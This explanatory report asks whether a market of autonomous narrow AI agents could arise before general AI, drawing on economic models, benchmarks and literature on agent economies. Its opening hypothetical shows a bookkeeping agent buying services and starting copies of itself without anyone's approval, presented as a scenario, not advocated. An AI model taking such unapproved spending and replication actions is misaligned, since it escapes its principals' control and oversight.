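# Could a Market of Autonomous Narrow AI Agents Emerge Before General AI?

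## The question and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as using software, sending messages or making payments. Suppose one such agent keeps the books for two hundred small firms. It reads their invoices and bank statements, makes the entries and prepares the tax forms. When a client forwards a supplier's contract in Korean, which the agent cannot read, it finds a translation agent belonging to another company, accepts a price of forty cents and pays, without anyone approving the purchase. When the year-end work comes in January, it rents more computing power and starts a second copy of itself to take half the clients, again without anyone's approval.

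The bookkeeping story does not seem to require a system that could also design a bridge or run a murder trial. The forecasting question is whether a whole market of agents like these, each limited in what it can do, could emerge before anyone builds general AI. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a single system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do. An agent market is a setting in which agents with different owners offer, buy and pay for services at agreed prices. Whether the bookkeeping story can do without general ability is disputed, and it is easier to judge one part at a time.

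### Three capacities

In this scenario, AI agents work autonomously for many customers, interact with each other, and replicate themselves. These three developments could arrive years apart, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or correcting each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it from A.0 to A.5 on a scale they adapt from driving automation. At A.3 an agent does most tasks alone but still needs its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts, to settle the critical points. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees the rest. At A.5 nobody oversees it. The gap between A.3 and A.4 matters a great deal when an agent has many customers. If the bookkeeping agent asks a human one question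 a day about each of its two hundred clients, and each answer takes two minutes, answering takes nearly seven hours a day, which is a full-time job that grows with every new client. The scenario therefore needs autonomy close to A.4, though only within a small area of work.

Interaction means more than many agents working at once. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days until it had one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. All the subagents worked for one owner, and none charged for its work. The bookkeeping agent, by contrast, has to deal with a stranger. It faces a transaction cost, the cost of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and making sure they are kept. It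 also faces a coordination cost, the output lost when work is divided and passed between workers or agents. Here, output can be lost because the translator does not know which clause the accounts depend on.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, think the current path leads to a vast, unplanned economy of agents that trade faster than people can directly oversee. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give a reason for caution about how well such an economy would serve anyone. Designers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, much as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every event. An agent may therefore bargain competently for something its designer does not want.

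Self-replication is an agent starting further working copies of itself without a person doing it. The word can make an ordinary event sound alarming, since copying software is trivial and cloud services routinely add servers by rule when traffic rises. The cases differ in who decides to make the copies and who pays for them. An agent that starts copies on its owner's account, up to a limit the owner set, is extending the owner's business. If the agent is also self-funding, meaning that it earns at least what its computing, tools and fees cost, it can keep multiplying as long as customers keep paying.

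### RAND's two worlds and what falls between them

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, models two futures. In Tool World, AI progress yields narrow, specialised systems that make people more productive while people stay in charge. In Agent World, which Sytsma associates with the arrival of AGI, agents do tasks at least as well as people, can replace human workers and can replicate themselves. The two worlds are meant to bound the economic possibilities, with annual growth averaging 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World. They are reasonable bounds, but as a description of possible futures they combine how broad a system's abilities are with how much it does on its own, and these can vary separately.

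| | Narrow abilities | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| People direct the work | Tool World: specialised systems that assist people | A general model that people keep as an assistant |
| The system works on its own | Missing: the bookkeeping agent and its copies | Agent World: agents that replace workers and replicate |

The bookkeeping agent belongs at the bottom left, and neither world contains it. The top right is less of a gap, because one of Sytsma's descriptions of Tool World covers AI that society never allows to replace human workers, however able it is. Sytsma concedes that reality is likely to be a spectrum, with automation in some sectors and only assistance in others. This variation between sectors leaves open whether an agent can be autonomous without being general.

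Some narrow systems already work autonomously. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions, and the systems they profile include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and a Waymo driverless car. The car carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and driving is all it does. It does not hire other cars or start copies of itself, and it is less certain that narrow systems can do those two things.

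In Sytsma's model, replication means that firms deploy more agents when agents are cheap to run. The number of agents equals the stock of computing hardware times a conversion factor, which can rise as computing gets cheaper after a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030. Firms could deploy narrow agents this way as easily as general ones. Agent World depends on generality because of a different assumption, that agents and people are perfect substitutes in production. Narrow agents don't meet that assumption, since a bookkeeping agent can substitute only for a bookkeeper.

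### Narrow in ability or narrow in role

A narrow agent, in the strict sense, can do only one kind of task or a few. A role-restricted agent runs on a broadly capable model but is confined to a narrow job by its instructions, tools or permissions. A customer may not be able to tell them apart, but removing the restrictions would show the difference. A Waymo car would still only drive, while a bookkeeping agent built on a leading language model would also write poems and software.

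Much of the recent excitement is about role-restricted agents. The new class of agents that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe runs on foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers equip with memory and tools. They point out that agents built on the same model can have very different profiles, depending on their tools and setting. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, not on which tools it can reach. A narrow role is therefore a choice that the agent's owner can reverse.

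Making that choice can be profitable. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it also had a version configured for lawyers, Astra for Law. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that Astra for Law scored higher than the general model on a benchmark of legal assignments.

On the role-restricted reading, the forecasting question is mostly about timing and institutions, because capable models already exist. The open questions are whether these models are reliable enough, whether payment systems and law can accommodate them, and whether a market forms before one of them becomes general AI. An awkward consequence of this reading is that the market could be running on the same system whose arrival it is supposed to precede.

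The scenario is less plausible under the strict reading. A narrow agent has to handle odd requests, hard bargaining and fraud with limited abilities outside its trade, and it has to compete with general models. General models can do well even in robot control, where specialists seem likely to keep an advantage. Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most of the AI systems built to control robots. One benchmark does not settle the matter, and a specialist may still win on price, but we cannot assume that it will do better work.

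### Before which general AI?

Whether a market emerges "before" general AI depends on what counts as general AI, and definitions differ widely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes two schemes. Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this binary and proposed five levels of generality, the highest being an agent that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. A market that forms when the best systems are at the fourth level would come before general AI under the second scheme, but quite possibly after it under the first.

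In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, set a lower bar by defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that require only a computer. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of human time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped it before launch and concluded that if AGI means consistently running a business independently, we are likely not there yet.

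The last criterion, running a business independently, is a problem because the bookkeeping agent meets it, with its clients, its supplier and its expansion in January. Using this criterion to define general AI rules out the scenario by definition, because the first successful agent would count as general AI. Sytsma's description of AGI carries some of the same risk, since it includes full autonomy as well as human-level ability in all domains. This report defines general AI as AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, which at least leaves the question open and is demanding enough that no current system qualifies.

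### Where AI stands in December 2026

Public models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The best-known measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the predicted chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended.

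By May 2026, METR's older set of tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

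Models have done worse at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

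OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rates by type of work range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 15.8% of freelance projects to a paying client's standard in July 2026, up from 2.5% when the test first came out.

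Models of the same generation can finish a week's work and fail at an afternoon's, depending partly on how messy the work is. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers. METR compares its human baseline to a new hire with little context, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Bookkeeping for two hundred firms has checkable parts, such as whether the accounts balance, and messy ones, such as what a client meant by "the usual arrangement". The scenario is most plausible in trades where much of the work is checkable.

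The time for such a market to form before general AI arrives may also be short. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Payment systems, liability rules and customers' habits usually change more slowly. If a market needed five years to build its institutions, general AI could arrive first, even if every agent in the market were ready today.

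### What would count for and against

The strongest evidence for such a market would be an agent that has hundreds of paying customers and whose human support staff stays the same size as it gains more. Payments between agents with different owners would also help, provided that somebody wants the services. A raw count of transactions is weak evidence, because one person can set two agents to pay each other repeatedly. Evidence of self-replication would be copies that pay their computing bills from the fees they earn. All of this would be much stronger evidence if the underlying models failed at tasks outside their trade; otherwise it supports only the role-restricted reading.

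Evidence against the scenario would include general models taking over specialist agents' work at the same price or less, or firms still needing a person to handle exceptions after years of trying to automate them. It would also include agents continuing to deal with one another only inside a single company's account, or copying themselves only where researchers had given them the passwords and money. The scenario fails if a single system reaches the chosen threshold for general AI before the market emerges. A network of agents might also come to do nearly everything people can, though no agent in it could do so alone. This possibility, known as patchwork AGI, is hard to count for or against the scenario because the market and general AI would have arrived together.

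## Arguments for many specialised agents and for one general system

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Early writing about superintelligence mostly imagined a single machine that has its own goals and redesigns itself until it can do anything. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of task-focused systems that together can do anything, with no general agent at the centre.

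Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats AI research and development as a set of tasks, such as choosing a network design, adjusting its settings and running tests. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate these too. By 2017 researchers were using machine learning to find better network designs, though people still had to decide what the search should cover. AI progress could therefore speed itself up across a whole field without any one system rewriting itself.

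Companies then offer the results as services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, takes in text and returns text. It does not need the tools for building AI, and its developer can use far more computing power to build it than a single translation requires. The developer can also pool the experience of every copy, as makers of driverless cars do, and test a stable product before releasing it.

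The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services. Some systems interpret a customer's request and suggest a design, while others build the new service, test it and monitor it in use. If nobody sells an agent that reads Korean leases, a bookkeeper's client can order one. If this process goes far enough, it covers every task. Coordinating other services is itself a service, and Drexler concludes that a general agent would offer no compelling advantage.

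Drexler limits the tasks a service performs, but not the knowledge it can draw on. Translating well may require knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, and Drexler accepts a translation system that has all of it. Such a system is closer to a role-restricted agent than to a narrow one, so Drexler's theory could be right even if no agent with narrow abilities ever succeeded.

Scott Alexander questioned this point in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people handle them with common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Drexler accepts that such work may need a broad model of the world and the ability to learn during the task, but still counts it as a service. This reply preserves the claim that no general agent is necessary, but only by counting very general systems as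 services. Alexander also wondered whether developers would find agents easier to train than services, in which case agents could come first.

Large language models soon provided some evidence. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler has since conceded that this significantly weakens the report's argument that a single general system would be too complex, and that general agents may be easier to build than they once seemed. Drexler still thinks the overall picture fits, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs, and generality makes this easier. This is a fair defence of how Drexler expected AI to be organised, but a weaker one of the order in which he expected it to develop,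 since the broad models came first and companies now make many of their specialists from them.

### Patchwork AGI

In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Drexler as a precedent but give trade between agents a larger role than he does. They argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, because AI skills are uneven. The same model can reason at doctoral level and then make a mistake on an easy task, so an agent has a reason to pass work it does badly to an agent that does it well.

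Price is another argument for specialised agents. Frontier models, the most capable available, cost too much for most jobs, and businesses often settle for a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists might keep a slight price advantage even if frontier models became much cheaper. Shared protocols let agents find each other, and in a market an agent could buy a skill it lacks. Tomašev and colleagues cite the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which agents use to communicate.

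One example is a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A takes the job and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can do financial analysis, although no member can do it alone.

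The example is already dated. Agents B and D differ mainly in their tools, and a leading model in 2026 can search, read filings and run code by itself. Its owner would divide the work only to save time or money. The paper also puts most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours, which the best models have since far exceeded. Models' skills are still uneven, but the argument for many agents now depends more on lower cost. Tomašev and colleagues also allow that the agents may be copies of one base model, in which case the patchwork would be a network of agents restricted to different roles.

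They expect the timing to depend on what agents can do and on how much it costs to put them to work. Suppose a general agent extracts the figures from a filing for 50 cents and a specialist does it for 5 cents. If finding, testing and connecting the specialist costs $900, switching pays off only after 2,000 filings. If it costs $9, switching pays off after 20. At $900, only the largest users switch, so each agent has few others to call on. The network then cannot combine many skills, and general ability emerges in it later, if at all.

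Firms had to reorganise before they saw large gains from electricity and information technology, and measured productivity fell in the meantime. The same could happen with agents, though standard protocols could shorten the delay. If protocols make connecting agents almost effortless, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could become complex very quickly, and a better system for assigning tasks could make it general quite suddenly. People might still do some of the work, and the network would count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs.

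### Gwern's case for agents over tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against a proposal to keep AI as a tool that provides information and lets people act on it. Holden Karnofsky's example of such a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. Gwern replies that people want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that.

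The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if closing a client's monthly accounts takes nine hours of computing and one hour of human approval, *h* is 0.1, and better software can make the job at most ten times as fast. As the software improves, a firm gains more by removing the person.

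The person may also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick.

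Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to compute can learn more efficiently, much as a clinical trial that may stop early often needs fewer patients. There is also a short proof that the best agent should at least match the best tool, since an agent can always give an answer instead of acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help, and it leaves out the agent's cost.

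The development of language models fits the economic argument better than the one about intelligence. The models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text that they did not choose. Developers then gave them tools and trained them to act, largely because customers wanted the work done.

Gwern's argument gives firms a reason to let the bookkeeping agent work alone, but it applies equally to an agent with general ability. One of Gwern's examples is high-frequency trading, where a program can be extremely narrow and still buy and sell faster than anyone could approve the orders. Whether a firm chooses the specialist depends on its quality and price.

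### When general models overtook specialists

A developer can spread the cost of one general model over every task it does, and better reasoning may improve its bookkeeping, translation and programming at once. The developer of a specialised agent has to recover the cost of data and training from one type of work, and may have to pay again when a better base model appears.

Some early evidence for general systems comes from medicine. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using a prompting method called Medprompt. It also reports that newer general models could outperform models with special medical training. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from clinical practice, most medical models scored below their general counterparts. General models also beat the strongest medical ones in *PsychiatryBench*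 (2025). These results don't isolate the effect of specialising, because *BRIDGE* attributes part of the gap to developers having built the medical models on outdated base models.

The same thing happened to Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. In 2024, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* reported that its proprietary models beat the leading general ones, with answers that amounted to 74% of a finished, lawyer-quality product. In May 2025, less than a year after those first results, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models beat that original system. Harvey had adapted the seven to its own platform, so this was not purely a win for general models. But according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), base models had risen from 60% to 90% on the benchmark. Harvey has little reason to exaggerate how well general models do without its product.

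Harvey has since gone back to specialising. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, which it made by giving further legal training to Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Harvey reports that on its own Legal Agent Benchmark, Tenet completes almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. By those figures, Tenet still fails about four tasks in five. It placed second on that benchmark and first on a companion test of contract work, and it improved on outside legal benchmarks that were not part of its training. Specialising helped Harvey only once it had a much stronger general model to start from.

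CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, suggests that a model tuned on one firm's private records may keep its advantage over general models longer than a model tuned for a whole profession. New general models often overtake profession-wide models, but their makers can't get a firm's private records.

### What specialists cost and how well they do

The hedge fund Bridgewater tried this with its investors' judgment. Its paper *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes testing models on six routine jobs, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor who follows the world economy. Leading general models were about 50% accurate when the prompt only stated the task, and in the mid-70s when it included instructions written by experts. Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight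 model, by training it further on examples of these jobs, after its investors had corrected the disputed ones.

Fireworks AI, a company that sells such training, did something similar with 100 tasks from Harvey's legal benchmark. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the cost of medical answers from smaller and larger models. The table shows these results alongside those of a model that Harvey trained to review documents in bulk.

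| Task and source | Cheaper system | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting financial documents, Bridgewater | Fine-tuned Qwen3-235B: 84.7% correct | Best frontier model tested: 78.2% | 13.8 times lower per task |
| Legal tasks passed in full, Fireworks AI | Fine-tuned Kimi K2.6: 15 of 100 | Claude Opus 4.7: 14 of 100 | $84 against $954 |
| Reviewing documents in bulk, Harvey | Fine-tuned GLM-5.2: answers 3.6 points better | Strongest alternatives tested | About one-tenth per answer |
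| Medical questions, *From Small to Large* | DeepSeek V4 Flash: about one point lower | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.32 against $3.29 per thousand correct answers |

The savings are much larger than the differences in quality. The fine-tuned model cost $5.60 for each legal task it passed, against $68 for Claude Opus 4.7, and the two models' results differed by one task out of 100. Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* makes this point about Bridgewater and its training partner, Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the Bridgewater and Fireworks tests. Fine-tuning kept its advantage in one newer comparison, in which Bridgewater (2026) reported in August that a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 at turning questions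 into database queries.

The medical row counts against specialists, because DeepSeek V4 Flash is a general model. A specialist that competes on price has to undercut small general models as well as frontier ones. However, in *From Small to Large*, most small general models remained well below expert performance.

Fireworks AI got its best legal result by combining two models. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, did the work and called Claude Opus 4.7 for advice on the parts where that helped. The combination passed 18 tasks for $368. It looks much like the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, except that it includes a frontier general model.

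Smaller specialists come closer to being narrow in ability. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts. It beat one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806), but not another, Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) describes a 38% relative gain in accuracy from small specialised models in legal and regulatory work. However, labelling posts is a very different task from keeping two hundred clients.

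A narrow model might instead do part of an agent's work. Many of an agent's steps are single tool calls in a fixed format. According to *Exstill* (2026), Belcak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks. If every call initially cost the same, switching that share to small models would cut the total bill by 36% to 68% on these estimates. The agent would still need a large model for the remaining calls, which are probably the ones where something unusual has happened.

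The evidence from doctors' preferences is less clear. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, the specialised tool OpenEvidence won 24.7 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. The best of the three general models, Claude Opus 4.8, lost slightly more often than it won. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, the questions came from its own users, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished. On questions from HealthBench, an independent benchmark, OpenEvidence's margin fell to 14.1 points.

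Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which 12 physicians from one institution graded answers to questions from a business version of ChatGPT, and general models did better. General and specialised models thus each did better on questions from their own users. Doctors may be taking different questions to different products, which would leave room in the market for both.

Nearly all the specialists that beat frontier models in these tests began as broad models. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, and the tests don't show that fine-tuning removed its other abilities. The results are good evidence that specialised products can sell, but they offer little support for the claim that agents with narrow abilities can run a business.

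### What bears on timing

Several of these arguments would hold whether or not general AI had arrived. A cheap translation agent would still be worth hiring in a world with general AI, just as hospitals employ porters although surgeons could push the trolleys. Gwern's reasons for preferring agents to tools, and Drexler's claim that an industry can be general without a general agent, also do not depend on when general AI arrives. These arguments concern the form AI eventually takes, so a person could accept all of them and still expect general AI next year.

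The same goes for an argument about demand. If no AI system wants anything for itself, every payment between agents must ultimately serve a person or an organisation. The forty cents the bookkeeping agent pays for a translation comes out of a client's fee. Agents could trade a great deal with one another, but the trade would shrink if the clients stopped paying. A few rich owners could spend or invest enough to sustain such an economy, so demand need not come from the general public. The argument limits where the agents' funding can come from but doesn't help predict when they will appear.

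Drexler predicted that high-level services would come before general agents, because agents that transform themselves are harder to build. General AI has not arrived, so he could still be right. But the specialised agents that now win comparisons depend on the most general models released so far. Progress in specialised agents is largely the same as progress toward general AI, which makes a long gap between the two less likely.

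Uneven skills also affect timing, because a gap in general models' abilities is a business opportunity only until a new model closes it. In Harvey's case that took less than a year. Specialists can respond by retraining on a newer model, and Harvey trained Tenet in two months on about 150 chips. But retraining this way depends on developers continuing to release strong open-weight models. Qwen, Kimi and GLM are all Chinese, and CMS warns that relying on such models could expose businesses to geopolitical risk.

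Deployment costs affect timing most directly, and they currently favour general models. A firm that buys one general agent has to connect and check one supplier. A firm that gets the same skills from ten specialists has to connect and check ten, unless protocols improve enough to make the other nine nearly free. An early market is therefore most likely in high-volume work where a specialist has private data and customers can connect to it cheaply. Bookkeeping might qualify, but a financial report ordered once a year probably would not.

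## Economic models of specialised agents, firms and growth

### Making or buying a translation

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets organise work well. His answer was that using a market has its own costs, now called transaction costs. A firm avoids them by telling an employee what to do, but as it grows, its managers have more people and work to keep track of. A firm should therefore do a job itself when that is cheaper than buying it. Economists call this choice the make-or-buy decision, and the bookkeeping agent makes it when it buys a translation instead of producing one.

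Suppose an outside agent charges 40 cents for a translation. The bookkeeping agent's owner could run its own translation agent, but that agent would sit idle most of the time, so each translation would cost 60 cents. If finding and checking a supplier takes $2 of a person's time, buying a translation costs $2.40, and the owner's own agent is cheaper. If software can find and check a supplier for 5 cents, buying costs 45 cents and is cheaper.

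Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to cause many shifts of this kind, because agents could make learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring very cheap. Agents can also bargain in ways that people rarely would, such as negotiating with many suppliers at once or starting more than a year before their principal needs anything, because this uses computing rather than a person's time. Purchases too small to justify a person's attention then become worthwhile.

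The complexity of the principal's wishes also matters. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where most people care about the price and the speed of the sale, with buying one, where they may care about dozens of things. An agent is easier to trust with the sale. By the same reasoning, narrow agents should be able to buy from each other fairly easily, since a bookkeeping agent needs little more from a translation than that it be accurate, quick and cheap.

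Shahidi and colleagues expect both "horizontal" agents, which work across many fields, and "vertical" agents, which keep to one field, such as tax filing, and may do better there. Vertical agents are not necessarily narrow in ability. They cite Harvey, a firm that customises other companies' general models, so a market of vertical agents could consist entirely of general models restricted to particular roles.

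Lower transaction costs can make a market work worse. When AI lets anyone send a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers receive so many that choosing the right candidate becomes harder. Translation agents could have the same problem if every bookkeeping agent asked all of them for a quote. Sellers can respond to better-informed buyers by making their prices harder to compare, and platforms can shut out agents they do not control. Many economists predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easy, but the differences persisted. Falling search costs are therefore weak evidence about what a market of agents would look like.

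Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more pessimistic result about trade itself. In their model, two agents each divide their money between their own products and the other's. An agent keeps the money it spends on itself, but gets back what it spends on the other only if the other buys something in return. In equilibrium, neither agent buys from the other unless each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. This result depends on a fixed stock of money circulating only among the agents, and on each agent always dividing its money in the same proportions. A bookkeeping agent that gets its money from outside clients can gain from buying a translation that is only slightly cheaper than its own, even if the translator never hires a bookkeeper.

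### Why AI might make firms larger

Agents could also reduce the costs of doing work inside a firm. If the bookkeeping agent's owner could run its own translator for 42 cents instead of 60, making a translation would again be cheaper than buying one for 45. We therefore can't use Coase's reasoning to predict whether AI leads to more trade or to larger firms until we know which costs fall further.

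Hadfield and Koh concentrate on the costs inside the firm. They begin with Frank Knight's 1933 remark that the chance of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Economists have mostly attributed the limits on human firms' growth to the difficulty of coordinating people. People pass on information slowly and know things they can't put into words. Many would also rather not work, so somebody has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk, though this is uncertain because it is hard to specify an agent's goals.

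They describe several ways in which firms that use agents could grow. As agents work, they generate data that the firm can use to improve them, and it can then copy each improvement to all its agents. This would work for narrow agents too. For example, the bookkeeping company whose agents handled the most accounts would have the most data on mistakes and corrections, so its agents might improve fastest and take the rest of the market.

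A firm could also expand into other industries in two ways. Its agents could apply what they learn in one field to another, which is close to what people mean by general ability. Alternatively, coordination could become cheaper. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. In their model, as AI lowers the cost of organising a firm, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. This does not require general agents, because one company could own a narrow agent for every trade and pass work between them. Those agents would not form a market, because they would all have the same owner.

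### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models these limits on firms formally. In its model, firms can hire people, who are scarce, and rent any number of copies of an AI at a fixed cost per copy. A firm's output depends on its competence (how good its workers are at the tasks) and its coordination, which determines how productivity changes as the firm grows.

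In their main example, the work requires coding and writing. The firm averages each skill across its workers, and its competence *L* is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

*L* = 2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower number, so excellent code can't make up for useless documentation. A coder with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 working alone. A writer with the reverse skills also scores 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 on both tasks and scores 5, although nobody's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It resembles the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, except that the workers combine their skills inside a firm rather than by trading.

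Coordination, written *y\**, determines how large the firm should be. In the example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is:

*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y\** − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The parameter φ sets its strength, and the example uses 7/4. The last term shrinks as the firm grows if *y\** is below 1, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest when the firm's size is:

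φ/(1 − *y\**) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Twelve of them produce 165.3 units in two firms of six, but 158.9 in one firm of twelve. Competence does not appear in the formula for the best size, so more skilled workers make a firm more productive without changing its best size. Imas and colleagues admit that the exact formula for output is somewhat ad hoc, and they prove their general results under looser assumptions.

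They then add two coordinators, who score only 1 at coding and 1 at writing but have a coordination of 0.97. Coordinators are the least productive workers in the economy when they work alone. But adding one to each firm of six raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, and the coordinators earn more than three times what they would alone. If agents are similar, testing them one at a time could miss much of the value of an agent that is good mainly at helping others work together, and such an agent might itself be narrow.

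### When a general agent beats two narrow ones

Every AI in the main model has the same skills. This report's own variation replaces the coders and writers with two types of narrow AI agent that have the same skills as them, (9, 1) and (1, 9), and cost 1 each to run. They compete with a general agent that has skill *g* on both tasks and costs *c* to run.

If all the agents coordinate equally well, firm size doesn't affect the comparison between the narrow mix and the general agent. The narrow mix has a competence of 5 per unit of cost and the general agent has *g*/*c*, so the general agent is better value when *g* > 5*c*. At equal cost, a general agent with a skill of 6 is better value than the mix, even though it is much worse at coding than the coding agent and much worse at writing than the writing agent. At twice the cost, it needs a skill above 10, which is more than either specialist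 has in its own field.

The threshold depends heavily on how the model combines skills. Averaging lets a general agent use its full coding skill and its full writing skill at the same time. Imas and colleagues also present a version in which agents divide their time between tasks. Half of the narrow agents then code and half write, which gives an average of 4.5 units of each per agent. A general agent that splits its time equally produces *g*/2 of each, so it is the better choice only when *g* > 9*c*. At equal cost, it has to be better than the specialists at their own tasks. This version seems closer to how agents work, since an agent that is writing documentation is usually not writing code at the same time.

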